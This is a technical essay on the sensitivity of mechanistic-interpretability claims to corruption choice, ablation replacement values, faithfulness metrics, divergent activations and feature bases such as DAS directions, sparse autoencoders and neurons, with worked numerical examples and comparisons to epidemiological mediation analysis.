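A test that finds no difference is only convincing if it can find one that exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word told the model to copy from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling attention heads impaired copying and disabling MLP layers impaired the memorised answers, so the two rules clearly used different parts. Here the same method gave a very different result:

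| | Same rule, new data | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

The first transfer figure is accuracy on new data relative to accuracy on the original data. The second is how much the extra connections helped with the other rule relative to how much they helped with their own. The extra connections slightly hurt performance on the other rule. This control makes the main result much more credible, although a four-layer model with two separate rules is an easy case.

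The circuits perform only approximately alike. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Subject–verb agreement did not show this asymmetry. A circuit can also seem better than it is if the evaluation keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

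Wu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about wording. When they found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. They infer that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and since nobody can test every template, they doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that low overlap alone doesn't establish this, but overlap near zero is lower than the 0.211 between two rules that did use different parts. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. Testing each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would provide much stronger evidence.

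Averaging can also hide real differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied existing methods to datasets that mixed two tasks which the model handles by different mechanisms. The methods returned one circuit that combined the two mechanisms and reproduced the model's behaviour well. The paper proposes grouping prompts by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group. Similarly, an average effect of 0.35 over all prompts can hide that some templates have an effect of 0.5 and others −0.1.

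### When a new corruption asks a new question

A critic could object that trying another corruption doesn't expose any bias, because when two corruptions give different results, each result is correct for a different question. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about noise, saying that changing its strength changes the experimental question. Trying another corruption does differ from varying ρ in this respect, since a nonzero ρ means the original estimate is wrong for its own estimand, while a second corruption doesn't affect the accuracy of the first result.

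The objection protects the measurement, but it may not protect a claim based on it. The claim "L5H5 has a large effect on IOI when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name" holds whatever happens when the names are swapped. But "L5H5 is important for IOI" covers both corruptions, because both turn a prompt with one right answer into one without it. To support this broader claim, the researcher needs to average over or vary the choice of corruption, and it counts against the claim if the two corruptions give different results. It also counts against the claim if the effect disappears after a modest reweighting of the prompts the claim was supposed to cover.

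A disagreement between results narrows a claim only if it has an explanation that makes further predictions. If L5H5 helps detect repeated names, corrupting it should matter much more when the corrupted prompt removes the repetition than when a repetition remains. Both results fit this explanation, which is more informative than the original claim. But researchers can usually think of an explanation after seeing the results, so they should test the narrower claim on corruptions and templates they did not use to arrive at it.

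If a researcher can show that noise damaged the model, as Zhang and Nanda did with the name movers' attention, the result obtained with noise is poor evidence for or against a claim about the component. If two circuits share few connections but each works on the other's prompts, the disagreement counts against a claim that one of them is the only circuit for the task, but not against the claim that the model uses one mechanism.

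In the example with two templates, the claim "this head helps with IOI" no longer holds once the second template makes up 83% of prompts. The claim "this head helps on the first template and slightly hurts on the second" doesn't depend on the mix of templates, but it doesn't cover a third template.

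## Varying the value that replaces an activation

Changing the corrupted prompt also changes the replacement value, which is the activation written into the component. Instead of taking this value from a corrupted prompt, many researchers use zeros or an average, a method usually called ablation. Researchers answer a different question with each choice.

| Replacement value | What the researcher writes in | Question it answers |
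|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | What does the component contribute in total, including anything it adds on every input? |
| Dataset mean | Its average activation over many inputs and positions | What do its departures from that average contribute? |
| Position-specific mean | Its average activation at the same position in many prompts | What does the variation between prompts contribute at this position? |
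| Resampled value | Its activation on another input, drawn at random | What happens if the component carries information about some other input? |
| Matched corrupted value | Its activation on the corrupted version of the same prompt | What does the difference between these two prompts contribute through the component? |
| Optimised constant | The fixed value that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the model do without information from the component? |

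Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. A head might write much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it. Zeroing the head removes that vector, whereas replacing its output with the average keeps it. Using an activation from a matched prompt is more selective still, because it also preserves what the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer is a country.

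*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) replaces activations with position-specific means, calculated from a large separate set of sums. For a sum such as 12 + 35, a single average over all positions would mix activations at the digits with those at the plus sign. Position-specific means avoid this, but they require every prompt to have the same kind of token at each position.

### Compared with what?

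Epidemiologists face the same choice when they decide what to compare a treatment with. The SELECT trial compared semaglutide with placebo. This comparison, called the exposure contrast, is part of the estimand. A trial comparing semaglutide with tirzepatide, another weight-loss drug, would therefore estimate a different effect, and a smaller result would not contradict SELECT.

A mediation analysis also requires a choice of replacement value for the mediator. The NIE for semaglutide sets each patient's waist to the size it would have been on placebo, which corresponds to replacing an activation with its value on a matched corrupted input. An analyst could instead set every waist to the trial average, or give each patient the waist of someone drawn at random, much as VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen's estimand does. The equivalent of zero ablation would be to set every waist to 0 cm. Epidemiologists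 would rule that out as impossible, but a network runs without any warning when its activations are set to zero.

### One activation, several effects

Suppose a model's output is the square of one activation. The activation is 3 on the clean input, so the output is 9. On other inputs, the activation is 1 or 3, equally often. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the output to 0, an effect of 9. Replacing it with the mean over the other inputs, 2, lowers the output to 4, an effect of 5. Replacing it with a value resampled from those inputs has an effect of 8 when the value is 1 and no effect when it is 3, so the average effect is 4.

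Zero has the largest effect because it also removes what all the inputs have in common, since the activation never falls below 1. The mean and resampling differ because the output is curved. Averaging 1 and 3 and then squaring gives 4, but squaring them and then averaging gives 5. For an output f that is smooth,

effect with the mean − average effect with resampling ≈ ½ × f″(mean) × variance

Here f″ is 2 and the variance is 1, so the gap is 1. If the output were instead three times the activation, there would be no curvature, so the mean and resampling would both give 3. Zero would still give 9.

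The metric matters as well. The last column below measures damage as the squared distance from the original output, averaged over inputs on which the activation is 1 or 3:

| Replacement value | Effect on the clean input | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 41 |
| Mean (2) | 5 | 17 |
| Resampled (1 or 3) | 4 | 32 |
| Optimised constant (2.24) | 4 | 16 |

Resampling has one of the smallest effects but the second-largest error, because squared error also penalises the scatter between one draw and the next.

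### Faithfulness scores

Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it and computing a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the other activations with position-specific means from prompts with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit under other reasonable settings and found some scores above 100% and others below 0%.

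Miller and colleagues found that resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically clear only when they replaced whole head outputs, not single connections. Scores were higher when they replaced connections instead of whole outputs, and lower when they replaced activations at every position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Scores also rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts to compute the mean. No two of seven earlier studies had used the same combination of settings.

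Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one connection only for information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing destroys the information. An earlier test searched for the circuit with resampling but graded the results against the circuit that is correct for zeroing, so three automated methods appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections and graded the results against the circuit that matched the replacement method. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

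They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In their view, a researcher should use zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and means if they take that decision as given. This explains well why zeros and means give different results. It doesn't justify a score that depends on how many prompts went into the mean, because nobody studying IOI is asking about an average of seven prompts per template.

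The replacement value also sets the bottom of the scale in a formula now in use, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the average performance and "nothing" means that every component has its mean value. The two ends need to match. In the arithmetic study, "nothing" replaces all attention heads and neurons, but the circuit run replaces only neurons from layer 16 onward. Even an empty circuit would keep every head and all the early layers, so it could score well above 0.

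### Optimised constants

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value adds misleading information, so the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input. Resampling a name mover's output in IOI could do both, because it removes "Mary" and may promote a name from another prompt.

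To isolate the effect of deletion, Li and Janson look for the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. No value chosen independently of the input can change the predictions less on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because the average change they cause is an average over their possible values, and it can't be lower than the change caused by the best single value.

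For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampled values and 33% as much as the mean. That is the same order as the squared errors in the example above. The component ranking from optimised constants had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched corrupted values, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zeros. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss was 62% lower with optimised constants than with means.

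In sensitivity analysis, the optimised constant gives a lower bound on a component's importance. With the same prompts and loss, the component matters at least as much under zeros, the mean or resampling. The bound doesn't cover matched corrupted values, which depend on the input, and it can fail if gradient descent doesn't reach the true minimum.

Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from other values to spoofing, but an optimised constant may itself help the model answer correctly. If most prompts in a task had the same right answer, a constant could supply it. The constant also doesn't have to be close to real activations, and no input in the example produces 2.24.

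*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calculates each constant while the rest of the model is intact. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, because the best values depend on what else the researcher has replaced.

### What later studies found

Some conclusions stay the same when the replacement value changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt show sums that are one too high and the model continues the pattern. The researchers replaced the activations of a group of attention heads with zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. In all three cases, off-by-one answers fell to 0% and correct sums rose to 100%, so the replacement had removed the off-by-one function and left ordinary addition intact.

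Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. Zeroing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as zeroing the task's own circuit. This could be because zeroing whole MLP blocks might break any task, but their conclusions held when they replaced activations with means instead of zeros. They also compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type, which helps to separate the circuit's role from the damage that any replacement on that scale would do.

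A better measure can also make the choice of replacement value less important. Gong and colleagues find backup heads with a score that depends on removing the name movers first. This score ranked a backup above another head 94% to 97% of the time across the four replacement values they tried. When heads were removed one at a time from the intact model, the rate ranged from 60% with zeros to 75% with means.

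Other results depend on the replacement value. Makou and colleagues warn that choosing zeros, means or resampled values may change which circuit a method finds for the same model and task. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, replaced activations with means, then repeated its tests with zeros. In one Llama model, keeping only a comparison set of heads and zeroing the rest preserved accuracy well, although zeroing the comparison set did much less harm than zeroing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

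Replacing activations with their means can also make a test too lenient. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits this way and reports that an early version of a resampling test was much harder to satisfy.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a continuous range of values instead of the list. It defines a circuit as patching-robust if the circuit's output provably stays within a set tolerance for every replacement value in the range. This guarantee is the closest equivalent to the bounds that epidemiologists compute, but such proofs are hard to scale to large networks.

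### Activations that no input produces

A replacement value can put a network into a state that no input produces, where its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent. Zeros and averages can cause divergence, but so can values from real inputs. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first activation from a run at (1, 0) and the second from a run at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing runs is certain to avoid divergence only if every combination of the individual values occurs naturally. Resampling a head also mixes runs, because it combines the head's output from one prompt with everything else from another.

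Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers don't respond to it. For example, if they use only the sign of an activation, changing it from 2 to 50 doesn't affect the output. The same change could still mislead someone studying a layer between that activation and the output.

It does harm when it activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which three units read four numbers, and each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

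unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A positive total means class A. The patch adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
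| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches turn class B into class A, but one works only through unit 3, which no natural activation turns on. The last row, calculated from the same weights, shows a problem with using means, because both class A activations give a positive total but their average gives zero. One safeguard that Grant and colleagues discuss moves a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural ones, but it would count this average as natural.

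Divergence can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal to the network, the patch that works through unit 3 still gives class A while the signal is weak, but the output switches to a third class once the signal exceeds 0.75. Based on the weights, the natural activations would not cause that switch until the signal reached at least 1.25.

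Grant and colleagues suggest checking a patched activation by fitting a flat surface through the nearest natural activations and measuring the patched activation's displacement from that surface. The researcher then adds the same displacement to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance, the patched activation's divergence from natural ones is probably harmless to a claim about the output. This check is approximate and can miss effects that depend on context. The researcher can also look for units that turn on in the patched run but never on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying harmful divergence, and their measurements covered interventions other than replacement with zeros or plain means.

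### A default set, and how to read disagreement

When the claim is that a component mediates a behaviour, the main result should use the matched corrupted value, because that value defines the NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that a mean defines neither a PIE nor an INT, since no input produces it. A reasonable default is to rerun the analysis with a position-specific mean, with several resampled values per prompt, and with zeros. The mean should cover enough prompts that adding more doesn't change the result, and the spread of the resampled results should be reported. The extra training needed for an optimised constant is justified when the claim is that the model needs the component.

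The researcher should state in advance which of these values fit the claim. If the effect is large enough to matter under some of those values but not others, the claim fails as worded. If the result differs only under a value that tests a different question, the claim stands but needs to specify its comparison. A head with a large effect under zeros and almost none under the other values probably supplies something the model needs on every prompt, so it may support the behaviour without helping the model choose between "Mary" and "John". Researchers can discount a result for divergence only when a check finds it, and they should run the same check on results that support the claim.

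With constants, the researcher can also look for a tipping point, the value at which a claim stops holding. In the example with the squared activation, replacing the activation with zero or the mean gives effects of 9 and 5, which both support the claim that removing the activation at least halves the output. The claim fails for any constant above 2.12, which is very close to the mean of 2, and half of the other inputs produce an activation of 3.

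## Varying the feature basis

The squared activation in the last example was a single number, so there was only one thing to replace. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a researcher has to choose a mediator from them before patching. The NIE formula doesn't determine this choice. M(a′) can be a head's output, one neuron or a weighted sum across a whole layer, and each has its own NIE on the same prompts. The feature basis is the set of units or directions into which the researcher divides the activations.

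| Unit | What the researcher patches | Where the unit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | All 64 numbers that the head computes (in GPT-2 small) | The network's architecture |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP layer | The network's architecture |
| Learned direction | A weighted sum of a layer's activations | A search for weights that affect the behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | The strength of one entry in a long list of directions | A second network that learned the list from ordinary text |

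To patch along a direction v, a list of weights with length 1, the researcher computes

patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h is the activation in the current run and h′ the activation from the other run. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Epidemiologists also have trouble with badly defined mediators, as the choice between waist size and body weight in the semaglutide trial showed. A patch such as "set this neuron to 0.37" is defined more exactly, but *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* warns against mistaking this precision for validity, since a precise intervention on a neuron doesn't show that the neuron stands for the concept in the claim.

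The comparison fails for badly measured mediators. If a quarter of the variation in recorded waists within each arm is random error, a regression will underestimate the effect of each centimetre by about a quarter. Software records activations exactly, so patching has no such error. Measuring a waist badly also doesn't change it, but a patch uses v both to read a value from one run and to write it into another. A badly chosen direction can therefore create an effect that the network doesn't normally have, whereas random measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller.

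### A mediator made from two non-mediators

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The first, h₁, is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, h₂, is 0 on both prompts, and the output equals h₂. The output is therefore 0 on both prompts, and the layer mediates no effect.

Patching h₁ from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Patching h₂ changes nothing, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2), does change the output. The projection onto v is 1/√2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the patch adds (1/√2)v = (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises to 0.5.

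The diagonal gets its variation from h₁ and its effect from h₂. No input produces an h₂ of 0.5, so the patch has also moved the network off its normal distribution. For a direction at an angle θ from h₁, the effect is cos θ × sin θ:

| Angle from h₁ | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| 0° (h₁ itself) | 0 |
| 15° | 0.25 |
| 45° (the diagonal) | 0.5 |
| 75° | 0.25 |
| 90° (h₂ itself) | 0 |
| 135° (the opposite diagonal) | −0.5 |

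The two diagonals describe the layer as completely as h₁ and h₂ do. In the diagonal basis, the layer appears to contain two strong mediators that cancel exactly. Noising along the diagonal also gives 0.5, so the interaction term (INT) is zero and doesn't reveal the problem.

The same thing happens in larger layers. Let Δ be the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, and g the change in the output per unit of each activation. If the output is linear, patching the whole layer has an effect of Δ·g and patching along v has an effect of (v·Δ)(v·g). The largest effect that any single direction can have is

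½ (|Δ||g| + Δ·g)

This is positive even when the whole layer has no effect, and it exceeds the whole layer's effect unless Δ and g point the same way. A search for the most effective direction will therefore almost always find one with a positive effect.

### The dispute over MLP layer 8

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and show that it occurs in GPT-2 small. They studied the signal the model uses in IOI to encode whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal to the residual stream, and name movers in later layers read it. MLP layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it.

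Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model behave as if the names had come in the other order. They found one direction in the activation space of the MLP layer's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

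The MLP layer affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns its 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activations therefore lie in the matrix's nullspace, meaning that changes there have no effect on anything, like changes to h₁. Makelov and colleagues split the DAS direction into a disconnected part, inside the nullspace, and a connected part. The residual stream has no such nullspace, so there they counted as disconnected whatever the name movers ignore when deciding where to attend. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, with the share of predictions it flipped in brackets:

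| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP results closely resemble the two-activation example. Patching along one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the entire layer slightly helps the model. Most of the direction's effect disappears when the disconnected part, which can't affect anything, is removed. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part reduces the direction's effect only a little.

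Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall with GPT-2 XL, which may explain why ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. ROME changes a fact by making a small correction to one MLP layer's weights. They show that in layers 20 to 35 these edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, and such interventions could work by the same illusion.

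Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a sound explanation can also have a disconnected part. In a layer like this one, even the average neuron has three quarters of its squared length in the nullspace, whereas the suspicious DAS direction has only about 42%. A large disconnected part is therefore suspicious only if the effect depends on it.

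Wu and colleagues also try to show that the test rejects a direction everyone accepts. They use the network with which Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third unit clearly carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues keep only the connected part of this unit's direction and patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. This happens because they leave the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. The definition of a patch along a direction requires length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes the output 5 again. In a footnote to their reply, they wrongly say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger.

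However, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5 after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles. They rely on the boundaries between heads, MLP layers and the residual stream to make the distinction meaningful in a real model.

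Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence. They regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and note that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as removing half of the logit difference. But the model in these experiments was much further from a tie. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of that difference leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the signal, so a component that removes half of it matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

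The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed just by producing one particular answer. This problem doesn't apply to the IOI result, which held on new names and templates.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the main IOI measurements, with 70% of predictions flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what the MLP direction means. Patching it changes the logit difference, so a claim limited to that effect is correct. Claiming that MLP layer 8 mediates name position requires arguing that the layer contains mediators that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with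 random ones. The whole-layer result supports their view, and anyone who reports a direction should report the whole-layer result with it.

The choice of unit also affects findings about attention heads. Wu and colleagues found that a direction in the combined attention output of layer 8 flipped 48% of predictions, but a direction in any single head flipped none. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured logit differences, using other corrupted prompts, and found that one of those heads, L8H6, had the largest NIE in the model. The single-head result from Wu and colleagues may therefore mean only that no single head carries enough of the signal to change the answer.

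### Features that depend on the seed

In 2023, many researchers had given up on neurons as units. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to provide better units. An SAE rewrites a layer's activation as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

where each d is a direction from a learned list, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant and e is the error left over. During training, a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one input.

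An SAE's features depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights, which should not happen if SAEs discover the units a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features to make the two lists as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and those that write it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared, and 30% were in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B.

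Even with nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so it was not obviously noise. Overlap fell as SAEs grew, rose with longer training, and depended on the SAE's design. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap in GPT-2 with smaller SAEs of an older type, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable.

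A feature that appears in two bases may not be the same mediator in both. If its two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, they are about 46° apart. If the layer's variation and its effect on the output both lie along one of these directions, patching along the other produces about half the effect.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAE features are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Others mostly repeated information it already had.

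Leask and colleagues then trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves. It broke down a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The researchers explain that larger SAEs form such combinations because training rewards having fewer active features. A small SAE might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

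For a mediation claim, this means that the unit may not exist in another SAE. A researcher can test "the blue feature mediates the answer" in the small SAE, but in the large one they would have to patch three features together, and if they patched them one at a time they might conclude that blue hardly matters. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for a practical tool, but a researcher who does this for a causal claim should also report the results from the sizes they rejected.

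The prompts also limit which feature basis the evidence can support. Joshi and colleagues give the example of text in which sentiment and topic always change together. In that case, no method can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature using those changes alone, so the researcher needs prompts that vary one without the other.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A direction defines a mediator linearly, but a network might store information in a curved arrangement. To allow for this, a researcher can apply an invertible function φ to the activations, patch some of the transformed values and undo φ. This tests whether the network follows a proposed algorithm. If the patched values represent a variable in the algorithm, patching them should have the same effect on the output as changing that variable in the algorithm.

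Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any such function, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it, so passing this test doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Their conditions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that every layer has some activation leading to each output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Roughly, φ can act as a lookup table. Because each input gives a distinct activation, φ can label each activation with whatever value the algorithm needs, and turn each patched combination back into an activation that gives the required output.

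Such maps are also learnable in practice. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer φ predicted the effects of patches almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The success of linear maps followed the model's accuracy more closely. Simpler nonlinear maps began to work as training progressed, so the complexity of φ can serve as a sensitivity parameter, where a claim that holds with a linear map is stronger than one that needs eight layers.

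The maps did badly on names that weren't used to train φ, so testing on unseen names protects against this kind of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex φ should be. Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't remove the subspace illusion, which can occur with only one direction.

### The case for single neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems. They don't depend on the seed of a second network, they leave no reconstruction error, and nobody can adjust them to enlarge an effect. The usual objections were that neurons are unreadable and that too many of them take part in any computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a circuit doesn't need more neurons than it would SAE features.

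In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are also mostly readable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that nearly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also reinterpreted a well-known image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as responding to the pointed V shape they share. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames.

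Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons had one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. The 70% figure depends far more on the standard for "one main meaning" than on sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

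These findings make neurons a sensible basis to include by default, but a neuron with a readable label does not necessarily mediate the behaviour. The label describes when the neuron is active, and only an intervention shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete understanding. The neuron's overlooked minor roles could matter for a mediation claim if the patch changes them too.

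### Running the sweep

A researcher can start with the whole layer or the residual stream, then try neurons, a learned direction and SAE features of at least two sizes. They should choose these before seeing the results and use the same prompts, replacement values and metric throughout. The learned direction needs separate prompts for training and testing, preferably with different names and templates. The residual stream is the best place to look for this direction, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything the earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through the stream.

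Anything that involves training needs to be run with several seeds. When an SAE feature has no close match under another seed, the researcher can look for a small group of features that has the same effect on the same prompts. If there is such a group, the claim can still hold for the group instead of the single feature. If no other seed produces such a group, the claim applies only to the original SAE.

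Random directions are a useful control, but a learned direction should easily beat them because the search selected it for its effect. When the output is linear, a random direction in a 768-dimensional space has on average 1/768 of the whole layer's effect. A fairer control runs the same search on a meaningless target, such as a label assigned to each pair of names by a coin toss. If the search finds directions for these random labels that work nearly as well on new prompts, its success with the real concept is weak evidence for an interpretability claim.

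The researcher can also rotate a direction until its effect falls below the threshold for the claim, and report that angle as the tipping point. The choice of what to rotate toward matters because, in a large layer, a random direction is nearly at right angles to everything relevant. Rotating toward it by θ multiplies the effect by about cos² θ, whether the original direction is genuine or illusory. The tipping point then depends only on how far the effect was above the threshold, much as an E-value depends only on the risk ratio.

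Rotating toward the connected part of the direction is more informative. For Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, this is a rotation of about 41°. Under the cos² rule, a random rotation of that size would reduce the effect by 43%, but this one reduced it by 71%. The residual-stream direction needed a rotation of about 24°, which reduced the effect by only 9%, compared with 17% expected for a random rotation. If the claim had required removing at least a quarter of the logit difference, the MLP direction would have failed before the end of the rotation and the residual-stream direction would have passed. These comparisons are rough because the cos² rule assumes a linear output.

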